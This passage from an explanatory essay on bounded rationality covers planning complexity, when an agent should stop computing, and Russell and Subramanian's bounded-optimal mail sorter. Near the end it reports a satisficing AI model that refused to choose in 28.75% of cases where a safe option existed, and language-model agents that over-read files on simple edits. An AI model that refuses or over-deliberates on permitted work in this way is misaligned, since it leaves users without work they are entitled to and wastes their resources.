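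These results all concern the worst case, so a particular problem may be much easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) studies problems in which different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different observations. In these problems, an agent that remembers only its most recent actions and observations can plan almost optimally, because older evidence soon stops mattering. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, extend the result to a larger group of problems, using a condition that is easier to check. Quasipolynomial time is still long. For n = 1,000, a quasipolynomial running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

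More information can make exact planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) studies an agent that sees where its next few actions would lead before it chooses. Exact planning takes polynomial time if the agent sees one step ahead but is NP-hard if it sees two or more. The hardness proof uses dense and irregular transitions, which many real problems may not have.

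A single decision can also be intractable if the evidence is hard to interpret. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers an agent that knows exactly how a signal is produced but must work out what the signal implies. Under a standard assumption, no efficient program can always choose the best action unless the same action is best in every state.

Suppose the lift is worth 10 to the mailman if it works and 3 if it is broken, while the stairs are worth 6 either way. If the robot always takes the stairs, it gets at least 60% of the best possible average value, whatever the signal implies. By Liu's theorem, no efficient deterministic program can guarantee even 61% after every signal from every possible source. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee in every case. If the guarantee only has to cover most signals, and there aren't too many possible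 signals, the robot can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by simulating the source repeatedly.

### When to stop thinking

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. For the robot mailman with two routes, computing saves 10 minutes of travel on average and takes 2, so its value is 8 minutes. The formula resembles the one for the value of observing a variable, except that the robot already has the timetable and only has to work out what follows from it.

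An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which the quality of the best answer so far rises in jumps, while the penalty for waiting grows at a constant rate. The agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its initial guess. The textbook adds that real penalties rarely grow at a constant rate, since they usually depend on deadlines that the agent may not know.

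A smooth version is easy to calculate. Let the quality after t units of thinking be 1 − e^(−t), and let each unit cost 0.1:

| Time spent thinking | Quality of the answer | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.532 |
| 2.3 | 0.900 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The agent should stop thinking when the quality of its answer is rising by 0.1 per unit of time, which happens at t = 2.3. After ten units, its answer is almost perfect, but the delay has cancelled out the benefit of thinking.

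### Thinking about how long to think

To find that point, the agent has to know how fast its answers will improve. Working this out takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. If the agent has to optimise each of these decisions before it makes the next, it never gets to the original problem.

Sometimes a rough rule avoids the difficulty. In the example above, an agent that always thinks for 3 units nets 0.650. If calculating the ideal stopping time takes half a unit, an agent that calculates it nets 0.670 − 0.050 = 0.620, so the calculation isn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise think for 5 units, but finding that out would also take time.

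In *What is Bounded Rationality?*, Selten (1999) uses the regress to argue against optimisation. When a problem is unfamiliar, the agent has no method for solving it and must first find one. Finding the best method is a second problem, which is presumably unfamiliar too, so the agent needs a method for that, and so on. Each level takes time, and the agent's time is finite. The agent therefore can't optimise, even if it takes its own limits into account.

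Ortega and Braun describe the same difficulty as a paradox. An agent that optimised under its constraints would have to solve a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent, which has no constraints to consider. In their answer, the agent searches until its resources run out, and an observer describes the result. This spares the agent the regress, but someone or something still determines when the search ends. Ending it at a poor moment makes the agent's choices worse, even though the observer can describe them just as well.

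### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by judging programs rather than individual actions or acts of deliberation. They contrast their standard with three others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which no real machine can do. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best possible deliberation for each decision, which brings back the regress because choosing the deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem.

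Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with known probabilities, and V(l, M, E) the average value that program l achieves when it runs on M. A program is bounded-optimal if it is:

l\* = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l that M can run

The program's running time affects V because the world changes while the program computes. A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with eight megabytes has about 67 million bits of program memory, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do best. Finding that program is harder, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to have found the best chess program for such a machine.

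They did find bounded-optimal programs for a simpler task. An automated mail sorter reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several reading procedures, which differ in speed and accuracy. If the next letter's arrival time is known, the sorter should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If it has no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by c, it should run the procedure with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time. When the next letter may come at any moment, it can do better by running several procedures in turn and keeping the best answer so far.

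Suppose a quick reader takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and when it does, the sorter must act on whatever result it has.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Slow reader only | 45% |
| Slow reader, then quick reader | 45% |
| Quick reader only | 48% |
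| Quick reader, then slow reader | 57% |

With both readers in the right order, the sorter has a fair answer after 2 seconds and a good one after 7. If the next letter arrives after 6 seconds, using only the slow reader would have been better. But the sorter doesn't know the arrival time in advance, and no other program built from these two readers does as well on average.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could use 40 neural networks. When six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks gained about 7% over the best single network, without any extra computing power. The gain was larger when letters arrived less regularly. The sequence always runs from less to more accurate networks, which leaves about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. A version of Bellman's method finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps. The designer runs this search once, and a sorter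 that handles six letters a minute uses the result 2,880 times in an eight-hour day.

If the designer has to learn the accuracy of each procedure from examples, the result is nearly as good. If every learned procedure is within 1 percentage point of the best one with the same running time, and every accuracy estimate is off by at most 1 point, the finished program loses at most 3 points.

### What a faster machine can make up for

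Strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve in larger problems, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The same k must work for all sufficiently complex environments.

They use this standard to build a program for unknown deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the deadline is 5 seconds. The program designed for 8 seconds is at least as good as the one designed for 5, but on the original machine it would finish after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes after 3.75 seconds, before the deadline.

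A factor of four is always enough, because the first suitable deadline in the series is less than twice the true one, and all the runs up to and including that deadline's take less than twice as long as the last run alone. If the separate programs are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the factor needed is four times their own.

When an answer loses value at a steady rate and there is no deadline, this universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have it stop once its answer is good enough, meaning that it reaches an aspiration level set to the quality that the best program for that rate would reach. Satisficing is then part of a program that provably does as well as any other, apart from the constant factor.

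The designer still has to choose the procedures, estimate the arrival times and decide how much effort to spend on the design. Even a small improvement can justify that effort for a sorter that handles thousands of similar letters, but it may not for an agent that faces an unfamiliar problem once. Selten's regress also applies to the designer.

### When the best policy makes a poor choice

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy takes the best action in every state. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, an online essay, argues that this fails when the policy has to be a program with limited computation. In its example, someone scrambles a random 512-bit string with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent sees the scrambled version and has to guess how many times the letter e occurs in the original string when it is written in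 hexadecimal.

In the essay's example, the right answer is 10. But a program with realistic limits can't recover the original, and there are far too many possible strings to store an answer for each. It does best to give the same answer nearly every time. That answer should be 8 rather than the essay's figure of 32, because 512 bits make only 128 symbols, of which 8 are expected to be e. So the best feasible program answers 8 in this state, even though 10 would be a better answer and take no more effort.

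A commenter pointed out that the scrambling function in the essay can give the same result for several strings, so there may be no single original. A function that pairs every string with exactly one other would fix this, and the conclusion would still hold. The mail sorter example also supports the conclusion, because the sorter's best program does worse than the slow reader whenever the next letter comes after 6 seconds.

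Bellman's equation would still apply if the state included the contents of the agent's memory and each step of computation counted as an action. But this new problem has vastly more states than the old one, and solving it would take even more computation. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single choice by a bounded agent was optimal, since even the best program available will sometimes choose worse than a bad program that gets lucky.

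### Whether satisficing is only optimisation under constraints

Some economists treat satisficing as optimisation with search costs, and both mail robots support this view. Hansson and Mayer call satisficing solutions optimal because their measure of quality includes computing time. Russell and Subramanian define the best program as the solution to a constrained optimisation problem, and that program can include an aspiration level. The house seller's best threshold also supports the economists' view.

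Even so, an agent with the best aspiration level isn't necessarily bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian note that earlier work on satisficing calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems but kept the agent's design fixed. A mail sorter that can run only one reader per letter gets at most 48% right, however well it chooses the reader. Letting it run two raises this to 57%.

Selten's regress is the main objection to treating satisficing as constrained optimisation. In *Some Remarks on Bounded Rationality*, he adds that the limits of rationality are motivational as well as cognitive, and that a theory of them has to start from experiments. Someone may be able to compare twenty insurance policies and still stop after three out of boredom. An economist could count the boredom as a cost, but almost any choice is optimal for some imaginary cost, so doing this is informative only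 if someone can measure the cost separately. Russell and Subramanian specified the speed of each network and the arrival of letters before they calculated the best program. When Dean and Neligh tested a specific cost of attention on students, it fitted the data badly.

A satisficing agent can also refuse every option, which an optimiser can't do unless refusal is one of its options. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small AI model built on Selten's aspiration adaptation theory. The model evaluates proposed computer commands against several goals, lowers a less urgent aspiration when necessary, and rejects all the commands if each violates a fixed minimum. When the researchers changed its priorities, it adjusted its choices correctly in 97.9% of test pairs, compared with 72.9% for a similar model that received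 the priorities as text. But in another test, it refused to choose in 28.75% of the cases where a safe option existed. A model with "none of these" added to its options rejected entirely bad sets of commands just as well, so refusal doesn't require Selten's theory.

Whether satisficing is constrained optimisation seems to depend on where the standard for "good enough" came from. The mail sorter's satisficing is constrained optimisation because a designer solved the constrained problem and put the answer into the program. Habit or evolution may have done something similar for people in familiar situations, though this would need to be shown in each case. When someone faces a new kind of problem, there may be no process that could have optimised the standard.

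### Agents that spend too much effort on simple tasks

Language-model agents, which use AI models to carry out tasks with software tools, have to decide how much to read and check before they act. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway use of resources among their recurring failures. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measured wasted effort as:

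(actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

In a simulation of 121 software edits, a policy that read every file before acting had an average waste of 12.9, meaning it used almost 14 times what it needed. On the simplest edits, its waste was 22.1. A policy that started with a minimal plan and looked further only if its edit failed a test had an average waste of 0.55. Both policies completed every task. Yin and Feng designed the first policy to be overcautious, and its waste was bound to look worst on simple tasks because it read every file even when the task needed few.

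They also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on five edits to a real program, with three runs for each set of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files. When told to start small, it used 18% fewer tokens, the units of text that such models process, than when told to be thorough, and 4% fewer than with ordinary instructions. On the simplest edit, changing a version number, it used between 4,100 and 4,700 tokens. The necessary file contents came to 212 tokens, though the total also included its instructions and the rest of the exchange.

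On the hardest edit, the thorough version used the most tokens, about 349,000 on average, and failed all three times. One run failed because it hit a limit on how fast it could use tokens, and the others failed because of wrong edits or running out of steps. With the ordinary instructions, the model succeeded every time and used about 260,000 tokens. Three runs are too few to establish how often extra reading leads to failure, but it didn't make the model more reliable here.
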